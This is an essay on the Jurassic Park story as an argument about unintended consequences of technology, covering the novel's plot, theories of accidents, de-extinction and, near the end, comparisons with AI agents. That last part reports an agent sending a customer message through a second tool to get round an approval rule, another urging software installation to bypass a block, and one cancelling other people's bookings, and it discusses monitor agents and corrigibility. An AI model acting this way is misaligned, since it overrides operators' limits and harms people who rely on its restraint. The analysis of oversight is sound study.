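# The Jurassic Park analogy for unintended consequences of technology, and where it fails for AI systems

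## What goes wrong in Jurassic Park?

*Jurassic Park*, a 1990 science-fiction novel by the American writer Michael Crichton, is about a theme park of cloned dinosaurs that breaks down before it opens. Steven Spielberg turned it into a film in 1993. The book and film gave the public a lasting picture of technology going wrong, in which clever people build something that turns out to have a property they did not plan, and they lose control of it. Some writers on artificial intelligence now apply this picture to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little human direction. Whether it fits depends on what goes wrong on the island, and the plot is more complicated than most people remember.

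### A park full of females

InGen, a Californian genetics company, is building the park on Isla Nublar, about a hundred miles off the Pacific coast of Costa Rica. The company's founder, John Hammond, wants the park to open in a year. Crichton treats the commercial motive as part of the trouble from the start. In his introduction, written like a report on real events, he complains that genetic research now goes on "in secret, and in haste, and for profit". Twenty people run the whole site from a single control room. When Hammond's investors become uneasy, their lawyer, Donald Gennaro, comes to inspect the island with several outside experts, including the paleontologist Alan Grant and the mathematician Ian Malcolm.

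InGen makes its dinosaurs using DNA from blood inside insects that bit the original animals and were preserved in amber. The DNA that InGen's chief geneticist, Henry Wu, extracts is full of breaks. Computers mend many of them by matching overlapping fragments. Where no fragment covers a gap, the laboratory splices in DNA from a living species, such as a bird, a reptile or a frog. Wu thinks of this as repair work. When Grant later asks whether any frog DNA was used, Wu says he would have to check.

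InGen tries to confine the dinosaurs and control their numbers in several ways. Electrified fences divide the park into paddocks. The geneticists have also made the dinosaurs unable to produce the amino acid lysine, so they should die outside captivity. Every animal is female, so the population should grow only when the laboratory adds to it.

The all-female population is the first safeguard to fail. Grant finds a piece of velociraptor eggshell in a field where the park's vet is treating a sick stegosaurus. Some frogs can change sex, and Grant eventually works out that the dinosaurs got this ability from the frog DNA in their genome. A few of the females have become males, and the animals are breeding. Nobody at InGen intended this, because they had used the frog DNA only to fill gaps in the dinosaur DNA.

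### The counting error

The park's computers track the dinosaurs by camera and count them, and the count has always matched the expected 238, so Hammond dismisses the eggshell as a bird's. Over the radio, Malcolm has the chief engineer, John Arnold, run the usual count, which finds 238 animals. Malcolm then asks for a search for 239, and the computer finds 239. When he asks for 300, the running total climbs past 244, 262 and 283. Then an error message appears because the computer cannot find 300 animals. Hammond takes the message as proof of a fault in the system, but it only means that the count ended short of 300.

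The explanation is that the operator can speed up the search by entering the number of animals to expect, and the search stops once it has found that many. If *N* animals are alive and the operator enters *E*, the screen shows the smaller number, min(*N*, *E*). With *E* set to 238, losing three of the 238 animals lowers the count to 235 and alerts the staff, but the count stays at 238 whether three animals are born or three hundred.

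Crichton's characters read the result off a screen, species by species. The encyclopedia article *Jurassic Park* reproduces the figures, and they add up to 238 expected and 292 found:

| Species | Expected | Found | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velociraptors | 8 | 37 | 29 |
| Procompsognathids ("compys") | 49 | 65 | 16 |
| Othnielia | 16 | 23 | 7 |
| Maiasaurs | 21 | 22 | 1 |
| Hypsilophodonts | 33 | 34 | 1 |
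| Ten other species | 111 | 111 | 0 |
| Total | 238 | 292 | 54 |

A surplus of 54 fits Wu's protest in the same scene that a few nests could not feed "fifty additional animals". LitCharts' study guide to *Jurassic Park* gives the total as 283, but that figure comes from the middle of the count. The velociraptor row is the most alarming because the park has eight of these predators in a pen and 29 more at large, which hunt at night, when nobody is watching the park. Grant supposes that the loose raptors and compys are eating the eggs and young of the bigger species, which would explain why those species have hardly increased.

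Dennis Nedry, who wrote the software, insists that the feature is not a flaw, and he has a point, since the program did what it was built to do. Arnold's staff always entered 238 because they assumed that the animals, all female, could not breed and so could not exceed that number. The resulting counts then seemed to confirm their assumption. LitCharts calls this a feedback loop, though "circular check" might be more exact, since nothing in it grows. The safeguard against breeding and the count used to test it relied on the same assumption, so both failed when it proved false.

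The staff also had height data that could have shown them the dinosaurs were breeding. InGen had released the compys in three batches, six months apart, so a graph of their heights should have had three separate peaks. Instead it had a single smooth peak, as it would for a population with young of every age. Wu recognised the curve as a normal distribution and saw nothing odd in it. Perhaps no one could have foreseen the effect of the frog DNA, though a biologist who knew frogs might have. But the staff could have detected the breeding afterwards just by entering a larger expected number of animals into the counting program.

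### How the animals get out

Nedry resents InGen, which late in the project demanded extensive changes to his system, refused to pay extra for them, and wrote to his other clients hinting that he was unreliable. A rival company, Biosyn, offers him money for frozen dinosaur embryos. He had long ago built a trap door, a hidden entrance to the software that bypasses its security, and he uses it on the evening of the inspection to open every lock in the building. The theft takes less than two minutes. He allows about three more to reach the dock and three to get back to the control room, where he plans to restore the system before anyone suspects him. But he gets lost in a storm, and a dilophosaurus kills him.

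Switching off the locks also cuts the current to the fences, although Biosyn is not paying for that. In a piece on the film, the technology outlet IT Brew classes the park as "fail open", meaning that its barriers stop working when the system does. A cash machine, by contrast, keeps its money locked up when it fails. IT Brew also faults the park for giving one programmer so much power, which seems fair, although underpaying him also made things worse.

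The game warden, Robert Muldoon, is not much worried about the fences, because the animals have learned from months of electric shocks to keep away. The tyrannosaur gets out that same night and attacks the visitors in their stalled cars. Later the staff restart the computers to undo the sabotage and fail to notice that only the auxiliary generator has come back on. When it gives out, the whole island loses power, and the penned velociraptors escape and kill Arnold and Wu.

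But by then some animals had already left the island. Shortly before the lights go out, Hammond's granddaughter spots something moving near the stern of a supply ship on its way to the mainland. Through binoculars, Grant sees at least two young velociraptors. The fences were still live when the ship sailed, but animals that young must come from the broods that nobody counted, which had never been fenced in. Gennaro gets the ship recalled. Other animals had escaped earlier and caused the unexplained attacks in Costa Rica that open the novel. At the end, after the authorities have destroyed the island with napalm, an unknown pack of animals is reported to be travelling through the mainland jungle, evidently surviving despite the lysine defect.

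### Malcolm's argument from chaos

Malcolm says he predicted all this before Hammond broke ground. On the flight to the island, which he has never seen, he announces that it is bound to fail. He tells Gennaro that he does not need to see it because the details do not matter. He bases his prediction on chaos theory, the mathematics of systems that follow fixed rules but are unpredictable in practice.

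The central idea is sensitivity to initial conditions. Malcolm explains that two cannon shells fired at almost the same angle and speed land in almost the same place, but two weather systems that start with almost the same temperature and wind can soon differ so much that one has sunshine and the other a thunderstorm. Forecasts fail because these small differences grow exponentially. If a measurement error doubles every day, an initial error of one part in a million grows roughly a million times in twenty days, which makes the forecast useless. Instruments a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by only about ten days. In general, a small initial error *d*₀ grows like *d*₀e^(λ*t*), where *t* is time and λ is a positive number that measures how chaotic the system is. The length of a useful forecast therefore increases only with the logarithm of the precision.

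Malcolm adds that simple systems can also be unpredictable. A ball on a pool table obeys elementary mechanics, but after a few seconds tiny dents in the wood make its path impossible to predict. He says that animals in a zoo also look like a simple system but will be unpredictable in the same way.

Malcolm explains chaos well, but his argument that the park must fail is doubtful. A system can be unpredictable and still stay within known limits. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Paris on a given day next spring, but everybody knows it will not reach 60°C. The ball in Malcolm's own example never leaves the table. To conclude that the animals are bound to escape, he needs another premise, which he takes from biology. He says the history of evolution is one of life getting past every barrier. Gennaro objects that zoos exist. Malcolm replies that zoos modify nature only slightly and still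 lose animals regularly, whereas Hammond is attempting total isolation, something closer to a space station on Earth. That reply provides most of the support for his conclusion, and it doesn't depend on chaos theory.

The failures in the plot also don't look much like chaos in the technical sense. They come from identifiable decisions, such as the choice of DNA for a patch, the number in the search box and the treatment of a contractor. Malcolm did tell Hammond in advance that the plan would go wrong in two areas, the animals' fitness for a modern environment and the park's ability to stop them spreading. The second forecast was impressive, but the first is harder to credit to him. He takes the sick stegosaurus as confirmation, but it turns out to have swallowed poisonous berries along with the stones it uses to grind its food. Gennaro reasonably asks him whether there is anything his theory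 does not predict.

Crichton seems to have seen the weakness, since he has Grant reflect that some people find Malcolm's uses of chaos theory "too glib". Andrew Ferguson, reviewing the novel for the *Los Angeles Times*, complained of "dime-store philosophizing". A more modest part of the argument still holds. A complicated project will contain interactions its planners have missed, so a plan that works only if nothing unplanned happens is a poor one.

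### What the film changes

The film made Malcolm famous and shortened his lectures. Linda Hall Library's *Ian Malcolm* (2024) credits it with introducing many people to the idea of chaos. O'Reilly's *Test, test, test* describes the scene in which Malcolm explains the idea by letting drops of water fall on a colleague's hand. Each drop runs off by a different route because of tiny variations. The film also reduces the novel's fifteen species to seven, according to the Washington State University page *Jurassic Park*.

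In the screenplay for *Jurassic Park* (Koepp, 1992), the laboratory now always uses frog DNA to fill the gaps in the dinosaur DNA, as a cheerful cartoon strand of DNA tells visitors. Wu says that the animals are all female because his team withholds the hormone that would make an embryo male. Malcolm asks how anyone knows, and whether somebody goes out into the park to lift up the dinosaurs' skirts. That joke is about all that remains of the counting error. In the film, Grant learns that the dinosaurs are breeding when he finds hatched eggs in the open, not from a count of the animals.

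Of the two lines people quote, "Life finds a way" is in both the novel and the film. In the novel, Malcolm says it to Gennaro beside the sick stegosaurus, at the end of his speech about evolution and minutes before the eggshell turns up. Koepp's screenplay moves it to the hatchery, where Malcolm is answering Wu's question about whether a group made up entirely of females will breed. The familiar wording of the other line comes from the film, where Malcolm tells Hammond over lunch that his scientists were "so preoccupied with whether or not they could" that they never considered whether they should. Malcolm makes the same complaint at greater length in the novel.

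In a larger change, no dinosaur reaches the mainland in the film. The survivors fly away and leave the animals on the island. The breeding also no longer has consequences, and none of the deaths depends on it. The tyrannosaur that attacks the cars leaves its paddock after Nedry's shutdown, and the raptors that hunt the staff leave their pen after the staff turn the power off to clear his sabotage. The laboratory made all of these animals, and the park knew about them.

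### Two steps, loosely joined

People who use the story as a warning usually reduce it to a creation that develops a property nobody planned and then gets beyond its makers' control. This can be called the emergence-and-escape framing. Emergence here means behaviour that nobody specified, especially behaviour of a whole that its parts do not show alone. Escape means passing beyond the limits that an operator has set. Summarising the story this briefly makes emergence sound like the cause of escape.

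In the novel, the dinosaurs' unplanned breeding explains only some of the escapes from Isla Nublar. It explains the young raptors that stow away on the supply ship to Costa Rica, who would have done so even without Nedry's theft, and probably the attacks on the mainland. The other animals escape for other reasons. The tyrannosaur gets out because Nedry, who has a grudge over pay, turns off the fences to carry out the theft, and the penned raptors get out because tired people misread the state of a generator. In the film, breeding doesn't contribute to any escape.

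Nedry also complicates the idea that the makers simply lost control of their creation, because he was one of the makers. He opened the locks deliberately but did not intend the deaths that followed. That makes the deaths an unintended consequence in the ordinary sense, which includes effects that could have been foreseen. Nedry surely could have foreseen these, since he programmed the park's security.

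### AI models, agents and sandboxes

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on large amounts of data, rather than from rules its developers wrote one by one. The models discussed here take in text and produce text, so on their own they can only answer. An AI agent is a program that repeatedly asks a model what to do next and carries out the answer, using tools such as a command line, the text window through which programmers operate a computer. The agent first sends the model a description of the task. Each time the model replies with an action, such as opening a file, the agent performs it and sends back the result. A run is one agent's work on one task from start to finish, and it usually has a fixed limit on how much computing it can use.

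Because an agent takes actions, its operators often confine it to a sandbox, a computing environment meant to limit what the agent can reach. A sandbox might let an agent edit the files in one folder but block its access to the internet. It is the closest equivalent to a paddock, but it is rarely sealed, because most useful tasks require something to come in or go out, even if only the finished work.

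Operators can also run many agents at once. Agents whose actions affect one another, through messages or shared files, form an agent group, which many writers call a "swarm". An operator may set up a group on purpose, with one agent assigning parts of a job to the others. A group can also form among agents that an operator started separately, if they find a place where they can all read and write.

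## How did the story become an argument about technology in general?

People were drawing lessons about technology from *Jurassic Park* long before there were AI agents. According to Schulman's essay *Jurassic Generation* (*The New Atlantis*, 2013), Crichton was mainly worried about the biotechnology industry, which had grown quickly in the 1980s with little to check it. But he also told an interviewer in 1993 that "science is too important to leave to scientists", and the reasoning he gave to Malcolm doesn't depend on dinosaurs. Other people have since applied it to crops, cloned animals, nuclear power and foreign policy.

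### The argument in premises

Without the plot, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A complex creation has properties that its makers cannot list in advance.
2. The makers design their controls for the properties they have listed.
3. Therefore some property will defeat the controls.

The premise about unlisted properties is easy to accept, perhaps too easy, since it also applies to harmless objects. Nobody could list every property of a kitchen table, including how it would behave in a flood. The argument depends mostly on the claim that controls handle only listed properties. That claim is true of the park's all-female rule, which blocks one known route to reproduction and is useless once an animal can change sex. It is much less true of a high wall, because the builder needs to know how well the animals jump, climb and dig, but can be entirely wrong about how they breed.

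The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that at least one of the unlisted properties defeats the controls. If a creation has *n* unlisted properties, and each has an independent probability *p* of defeating the controls, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Nobody knows *n* or *p* for a new technology, but if *p* were 1%, twenty unlisted properties would give a chance of 18%, and three hundred would give 95%. So "will" is fair when there are a great many opportunities for failure, but otherwise only "might" is justified.

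A property that defeats the controls may still do little harm. When the film trended online in 2025, We Got This Covered's *'Jurassic Park' trends as everyone wonders the same thing* joked that a few extra dinosaurs hardly matter in a dinosaur zoo, and that the real lesson is to vet your employees. This is a fair reading of the film, where the breeding kills no one, but it is less fair to the novel, where the uncounted raptors reach a ship.

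The usual answer to the argument is to add more safeguards, but this helps much less when the safeguards share an assumption. Two safeguards that each fail one time in a hundred, independently, will fail together one time in ten thousand. If both rest on one assumption that is wrong one time in a hundred, they will fail together about that often, and the second adds almost nothing. The park's all-female population and its animal count shared an assumption in this way. Schulman describes another example from early in the novel. A researcher sends a laboratory the half-eaten remains of what looks like a mutant lizard. Nobody there can identify the species, so the laboratory repeats the researcher's guess, and the researcher takes this as confirmation.

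### Merton, Collingridge and Perrow

Scholars had been working on the same problem for decades. In "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action" (1936), the American sociologist Robert Merton asked why deliberate actions so often have effects that nobody expected. He gave five sources, and none of them requires a complicated machine. Four have some counterpart in the park:

| Merton's source | What he meant | In the park |
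|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | People lack the knowledge they would need to foresee the effect | InGen does not know that frog DNA will let females become males |
| Error | People misjudge the situation, often by assuming that what worked before will work again | The staff keep entering 238 because the count has always come out right |
| "Imperious immediacy of interest" | People want the intended result so much that they ignore other effects | Nedry wants the embryos and gives little thought to the fences |
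| Basic values | People act because their values demand it, without weighing the consequences | Hammond insists on "real" dinosaurs |
| Self-defeating prediction | A public forecast changes what people do and so makes itself false | No counterpart, since Hammond ignores Malcolm's forecast |

Hammond's values fit Merton's account least well. Merton was thinking of cases like the Protestant work ethic, in which pious people worked hard, spent little, and grew rich enough to undermine their own austerity. In the novel, Wu tells Hammond that animals patched with modern DNA are already only approximations of dinosaurs, so InGen might as well engineer them to be slow and docile. Hammond refuses, but it is hard to tell whether he believes in authenticity or wants to sell tickets.

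Merton also cautioned that unforeseen effects need not be bad, and that acting on incomplete knowledge is often reasonable because learning more takes time and effort. The popular argument tends to leave out both points. *Lessons from “Jurassic Park”* (2019), a blog post by a junior fellow at the Pacific Council, a Los Angeles foreign-affairs organisation, extends the argument from genetically modified crops to foreign policy, claiming that every action the United States takes abroad will have unforeseen outcomes, some good and some harmful. This is probably true, but a warning that applies equally to every policy can't help anyone choose between them.

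The British scholar David Collingridge was more interested in timing. His book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to say what to change. By the time the harms are plain, people and industries depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. A British royal commission in the 1900s thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

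Collingridge accepted that makers cannot list every harm in advance, but he did not think this made control impossible. He advised choosing technologies whose mistakes people can find early and correct easily. In the park, searching for 300 animals early on would have taken no real effort. By the end, control requires napalm, which comes too late to stop the animals that have reached the mainland.

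Charles Perrow, another American sociologist, came closest to Malcolm's view that some projects are bound to go wrong. He wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, and argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that meet two conditions:

- **Interactive complexity:** parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and that the operators cannot see or quickly understand.
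- **Tight coupling:** a change in one part spreads to others fast, with so little slack that nobody has time to step in.

Charles Perrow called accidents like the one at Three Mile Island "normal" because they are built into the system, though he expected them to be rare. A relief valve there stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. The operators thought the light meant the valve was shut, and they cut back the emergency cooling water.

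The park's final blackout fits this well, since the staff misread which generator is running and then every fence loses power at once. Nedry's earlier shutdown is also tightly coupled, because the locks and fences go off together, but it begins with his theft, so its cause is easy to understand.

The breeding, by contrast, was loosely coupled, although the interaction behind it was very well hidden. A patch in the genome undid a safeguard that nobody thought it could affect. But the animals multiplied over many months, and someone could have noticed at any point. On Perrow's theory this accident was avoidable, even though it is the part of the story that best fits the emergence-and-escape framing.

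Perrow's claim is also narrower than the three-line argument, because it applies only to systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. He left dams out of the dangerous group because he considered them tightly coupled but simple, and universities because he considered them complex but loosely coupled. He included work on recombinant DNA, the splicing together of genes from different organisms, alongside nuclear plants, and recommended restricting it. Todd La Porte and other researchers at Berkeley answered him by studying air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which seem to meet both conditions and still run for long periods without a serious accident. They credited training and overlapping checks. Perrow's defenders can say that he never expected frequent accidents, but that makes his theory hard to test.

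### Crops, clones and dire wolves

Biologists themselves often bring up *Jurassic Park*. On a University of Edinburgh blog, Deborah Scott describes a proposal by Richard Solé and colleagues to "terraform" the Earth with synthetic organisms. The researchers anticipated the objection that organisms designed to limit their own numbers would eventually escape their genetic safeguards, and called this the "Jurassic Park Effect". An engineer could use this version of the story's argument because it specifies a particular control and a way it could fail.

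Modified crops have escaped containment. The Pacific Council's post makes the comparison in general terms, noting that they have proved harder to contain than people first thought. In 2004, Lidia Watrud and colleagues found that pollen from a herbicide-resistant grass in Oregon field trials had fertilised plants up to 21 kilometres away. The escaped grass became a nuisance to farmers and to the people who manage irrigation ditches, but it fell far short of a disaster.

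On cloning and reproductive technology, Schulman has a complaint that I think goes deeper than most.

The story leads people to look for accidents, but he is most troubled by uses of technology that would work as intended, such as parents selecting children to fit their preferences. He says critics of these aims end up predicting unintended consequences anyway, because the public already fears such consequences.

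De-extinction, the attempt to recreate lost species, invites the comparison more than anything else. In April 2025 the Dallas company Colossal Biosciences announced that it had brought back the dire wolf, a large predator that died out around 11,500 years ago. The social media account of the *Jurassic World* films posted, "We see no possible way this could go wrong." Waddick and Weise, in *A Company Tried to Bring Back the Dire Wolf*, noted that a rich businessman was again keeping a recreated predator on a private reserve.

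Colossal had made something more modest. Scientific American's *This Company Claimed to ‘De-extinct’ Dire Wolves. Then the Fighting Started* explains that its scientists took grey wolf cells, made 20 edits at 14 places in the genome, and cloned the edited cells using dog eggs and surrogate dogs. Fifteen of the edits match dire wolf sequences, but the two species differ by about 12 million DNA letters. The biologist Jerry Coyne (2026), in *Colossal Biosciences continues to tout its faux “dire wolves”*, calls the result a grey wolf with a few changes to its appearance. Tom Gilbert, a geneticist who advises Colossal, similarly called it "a dog with 20 edits" in comments to *Nature*, whose report Scientific American reprinted.

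Den of Geek's *What Counts as a Real Dire Wolf?* points out that this reverses the method in the novel. InGen starts with dinosaur DNA and fills the gaps from modern animals, while Colossal starts with a modern animal and edits it towards an extinct one. Beth Shapiro, Colossal's chief scientist, replied to the critics that "proxy dire wolves" would also be correct, and that the company chose "dire wolves" because the animals look like dire wolves and have their key traits.

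The closer Colossal's animals are to real dire wolves, the stronger the comparison with Jurassic Park. If critics of the name are right, the animals are almost entirely grey wolf, and biologists know a good deal about how grey wolves behave. A true dire wolf would be an animal that no one has ever observed. Specialists at the International Union for Conservation of Nature stressed that knowledge of the species' behaviour is limited because it is extinct, in a statement included in The Wildlife Society's *Are dire wolves back and what would that mean*.

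Colossal keeps the wolves on 800 hectares behind a three-metre wall and says it will not release them. Ben Novak, who leads a non-profit project to recreate the passenger pigeon, told *Nature* that the wolves fit "the Jurassic Park model of de-extinction beautifully", meaning that they exist for spectacle.

The company's mammoths are a harder case because it does want to release them into the wild. In NPR's *Colossal Biosciences breeds controversy while trying to revive mammoths* (2026), the biologist Jeanne Loring warns that the result could be catastrophic: "There's too many variables that we don't understand." This is the premise about unlisted properties, and she names no particular failure or mechanism. Colossal answers that releasing the animals would be safe and that mammoths could help to preserve the Arctic permafrost, but an expected benefit is not evidence of safety. Collingridge's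 advice seems more useful than either statement. Kluger (2026), in *The Woolly Mammoth’s Comeback Is Taking Longer Than Expected*, reports that Colossal now expects the first mammoths in the 2030s, so there is still time to decide how anyone would monitor a herd or recall it.

Ben Lamm, Colossal's chief executive, has responded to the comparison by insisting that dinosaurs are out of reach because no dinosaur DNA is available, according to City AM's *SXSW London*. He has also embraced it. When the company announced two more pups in December 2026, he told Lichtenberg in *The billionaire behind the new dire wolf puppies insists Pikachu isn't next* (2026), "We don't shy away from the *Jurassic Park* narrative." He said that Hammond had wanted to use genetics to inspire the world and that Colossal partly shared that aim.

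Scott thinks the reply about dinosaurs can close off discussion, because if the test is whether scientists can make a dinosaur, anything less seems to need no new rules. She writes that negotiators of the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on the safe handling of modified organisms, declined to cover genetic material from fossil or resuscitated organisms because *Jurassic Park* was "good fiction". She also notes that people use the story to express distrust either of arrogant scientists or of a public gullible enough to believe in the dinosaurs.

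### Gould's complaint and the problem of fiction

In "Dinomania", a review in *The New York Review of Books* of 12 August 1993, the American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould objected that the film kept Malcolm but replaced his argument about complex systems with an old Hollywood theme, that people should not interfere with nature. The lunch scene supports this objection. In it, Malcolm tells Hammond that dinosaurs had their chance and nature selected them for extinction, which has nothing to do with whether anyone can predict what they will do. A 1993 remark by Crichton, who worked on the screenplay, partly answers the objection. Slant Magazine quotes him as saying that such a film is "not the format to have extended discussions on the scientific paradigm".

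People who use the story as a warning can also reply that they don't need chaos theory, since the premises above require only that makers have incomplete knowledge. But to claim that failure is certain, as Malcolm does, they would need stronger premises, such as Perrow's two conditions.

Gould also attacked the genetics. In a passage quoted by a Goodreads reader, he says that a code made of, for example, 80 percent dinosaur DNA and 20 percent frog DNA could never direct an embryo's development. In the novel, an accidental ingredient gives the animals a useful new ability. But in real organisms, an arbitrary change is much more likely to break something, so most unplanned properties will be defects. Evolution does produce useful surprises, but by discarding a huge number of failures.

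Another objection is that Crichton invented the disaster. Lamm made a version of it at a 2024 festival panel, where he called the film "a dystopian movie to entertain people" and doubted that one about geneticists saving rhinos would have sold as many tickets (The Austin Chronicle, 2024). He has an obvious interest in saying so, but he is right that the events were chosen to entertain. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued more generally in a 2007 essay, "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence", that authors pick events to suit a plot, yet readers treat them as if they were cases from history.

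In probability theory, an observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The hypothesis here is that complex technologies usually escape control, and the observation is that Crichton wrote a novel in which one does. A thriller writer would have written that novel whether or not the hypothesis is true, so the two probabilities are about equal, and the novel should not change a reader's estimate of how likely the hypothesis is.

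A story can show how something might fail without showing how often it does. A search that stops at the expected number is a real kind of mistake, and programmers can look for it in real software no matter who thought of it first. A fair estimate of how often systems fail needs actual cases of both accidents and safe operation, so it matters how people collect them. Perrow started from accidents, which reveals little about the plants that ran safely, while La Porte's group looked for organisations with good records.

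Schulman cites nuclear power as a technology that people oppose for reasons like Malcolm's, even though its record shows it to be safe. Perrow thought it so prone to accidents that society should abandon it. Some evidence supports each view. Chernobyl and Fukushima happened after Perrow's book, but nuclear plants have still killed far fewer people per unit of electricity than coal has. Whether a technology will have accidents is a separate question from how much harm it does overall, and Jurassic Park conflates the two by ending with its characters fleeing to a helicopter.

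Scott also observes that although the park's controls fail in unexpected ways, the tyrannosaur does the kind of harm anyone would expect. Real unintended effects can be much harder to see, like the changes in a habitat years after someone releases a new animal into it.

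## Who compares AI agents to Jurassic Park, and what do they claim?

Writers began comparing AI to the park soon after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. In *AI's Jurassic Park moment*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus cited Crichton's warnings about unintended consequences and Malcolm's line about could and should. Marcus was worried about misinformation. Nielsen (2023), in a note with the same title, quotes his reasons: the systems often make mistakes, cost almost nothing to run, and let people produce falsehoods on a huge scale. This version of the analogy doesn't involve an escape, because a chatbot only answers questions.

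AI agents fit the Jurassic Park story better than passive tools do because they can act on their own. In *Will Artifical Intelligence be our Jurassic Park?* (2024), tmonster pointed out that a car stays still until someone presses the pedal, whereas dinosaurs and the AI systems he expected to see can do things no one asked for.

By 2026 several security specialists were comparing AI agents to Jurassic Park, but they were making separate claims, and a reader can accept one without accepting the others. Some criticise the decision to build AI, or the speed at which companies are building it. Others describe how agents behave once they are built.

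### Could and should

In *AIs as Modern Genies*, computer scientist Barath Raghavan and security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) mention Malcolm only briefly, listing his complaint about scientists with King Midas, Frankenstein and HAL, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They treat all of these as stories about hubris. By this they mean the belief that you can control the world by describing what you want and letting powerful forces carry it out, which goes beyond arrogance.

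Their version is stronger than Malcolm's because it doesn't depend on scientists being thoughtless. Modern economies, they say, absorb enormous changes so smoothly that people have no time to decide whether they want them. AI makes this worse because it quickly gives people what they ask for, and few others have to agree first. Whether we should do something is then a question for the public as well as for engineers, and people can answer it without technical training, just as they can vote on where to put a power station without studying nuclear physics.

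Malcolm's charge, that the makers never ask whether they should, doesn't fit AI companies very well. Alex Berenson, a journalist, notes in *Dreams of future past* that caution was a big part of OpenAI's early story and is a big part of Anthropic's now. He doesn't believe either company, because both keep racing to make their models more capable. He quotes a speech from the novel in which Malcolm gives the scientists' usual excuse: "If they don't do it, someone else will." But a company that offers this excuse has at least considered whether it should build the technology. Whether the excuse is good depends on what the company's rivals would really do, and it looks worse when every rival offers it too. To show that the companies reached the wrong answer, a critic needs an argument about the harms and benefits of AI, which the film can't provide.

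The complaint is also not a prediction about how agents will behave. Someone who thinks Hammond had no right to recreate dinosaurs would think so even if the fences had held. Raghavan and Schneier describe some misbehaving agents, including one that got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. That case shows that an agent can carry out a request in a way its user never wanted, but it doesn't settle whether anyone should have built the agent.

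### In haste and for profit

The German journalist Wolfgang Kerler reread the novel *Jurassic Park* in 2025 and was surprised by how current it felt. In his 1E9 article *Warum der 35 Jahre alte Roman Jurassic Park perfekt zum KI-Hype passt* ("Why the 35-year-old novel *Jurassic Park* is a perfect fit for the AI hype"), he calls the dinosaurs an allegory of generative AI. He describes both as impressive, complex inventions that develop behavior of their own. He says their clever makers do not fully understand them but release them anyway because they stand to earn billions.

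Kerler is more interested in InGen, the company, than in its animals. InGen works in secret, competes for talent and computing power, answers to impatient investors and gives demonstrations that go wrong. He sees the same habits in OpenAI, Google and Meta, which pay huge sums for researchers and promise to benefit humanity but prefer not to show outsiders how their technology works. Companies like this were so unfamiliar in Germany in 1990 that the first German edition left out the word "start-up".

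Kerler claims that competition leads companies to release products before they have learned what they could about them. The best support for this comes from details in the novel that tmonster quotes. Arnold tells Hammond that the tyrannosaurs sometimes get sick from drinking lagoon water, that female triceratops kill one another unless the staff split them into small groups, and that the stegosaurs get blisters on their tongues. Nobody knows the cause of the killings or the blisters. InGen has also sped up the animals' growth, which Hammond explains by saying, "We have investors to consider." Every maker has incomplete knowledge, but InGen's staff knew of specific problems they did not understand, and their schedule left little time to investigate them.

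Berenson is less convincing when he repeats Crichton's history of science, in which researchers worked openly for four centuries after Galileo, until the biotechnology boom. Galileo announced some discoveries as anagrams so that he could claim priority without revealing them to his rivals. He also got a large pay rise after presenting a telescope to the rulers of Venice. Secrecy and profit were therefore part of science long before biotechnology start-ups, though the sums have grown. Berenson remarks that AI companies are chasing trillions rather than the billions Crichton imagined.

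Haste also explains only some of the park's failures. More time would not have corrected the count, because the staff saw no reason to look for more than 238 animals.

### Telling an agent what not to do

Aaron Stanley, who is in charge of security at the software company dbt Labs, argued at a 2026 conference for AI engineers that *Jurassic Park* is about human arrogance rather than raptors or "underpaid software engineers". In *AI's Jurassic Park Period*, Stanley (2026) compares the dinosaurs' urge to breed with an agent's urge to finish its task. Stanley expects an agent to find another route if its operator rules one out.

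Stanley gave an example from his own work. He had told an agent to ask before using its message-sending tool. When he asked it to draft a message to a customer and show it to him for approval, the agent went ahead without asking, using a different tool that didn't enforce the rule. It admitted this when he challenged it. Stanley stresses that the agent never tried to break out of its sandbox or do anything it lacked permission to do. In another case, an agent that couldn't reach a website suggested that its user install software to get around the restriction, but a separate control blocked the installation.

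An instruction reaches the model as text, which influences what it writes next without forcing it to comply. A technical limit, such as a permission check, is part of the surrounding software and applies whatever the model writes. But it covers only the actions its designers thought of, so an agent may be able to get around it by using a second tool. Stanley concludes that sandboxes, filters and logs are necessary but not sufficient, because an agent can violate its operator's intentions while the system looks compliant.

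He wants agents to be corrigible, or roughly, willing to accept correction. When a task conflicts with a constraint, the agent should stop and explain, and only someone or something outside it should be able to lift the constraint. He also wants a second, equally capable agent to check whether the first is respecting the spirit of its limits, and to describe any conflict to a human in plain language. He admits that this would cost more, might slow things down and would not remove the risk.

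Stanley's examples show that instructions can fail, but not how often. His claim that the agent understood the rule and chose to break it is harder to establish. Models readily apologise when accused, so what the model wrote before it acted would be better evidence than its later confession. Whether the agent understood the rule may not matter much to an operator, since the customer receives the message either way.

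The dinosaurs are a poor match for Stanley's complaint that his agent broke a rule, because nobody gave the dinosaurs instructions. JW (2026) writes in *Agentic Park* that dinosaurs have no concept of obedience and act on their nature within inadequate constraints. JW, who is promoting a product for controlling agents, thinks the same is true of agents, but Stanley's agent had been given a rule.

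The dinosaurs' urge to breed is also an awkward match for an agent's urge to complete its task. InGen tried to prevent breeding, whereas developers train agents to complete tasks, and Stanley calls that urge "just their programming". In his examples, developers didn't plan how the agent would complete its task.

Stanley makes a better comparison when he says today's agents are like his younger self, a keen employee who cared too much about getting the job done. About twenty years ago, he arrived to collect evidence for a US securities investigation without the USB key that his software needed. Instead of going back for it, he improvised with a backup method, which altered the timestamps on the evidence.

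### "Clever girl"

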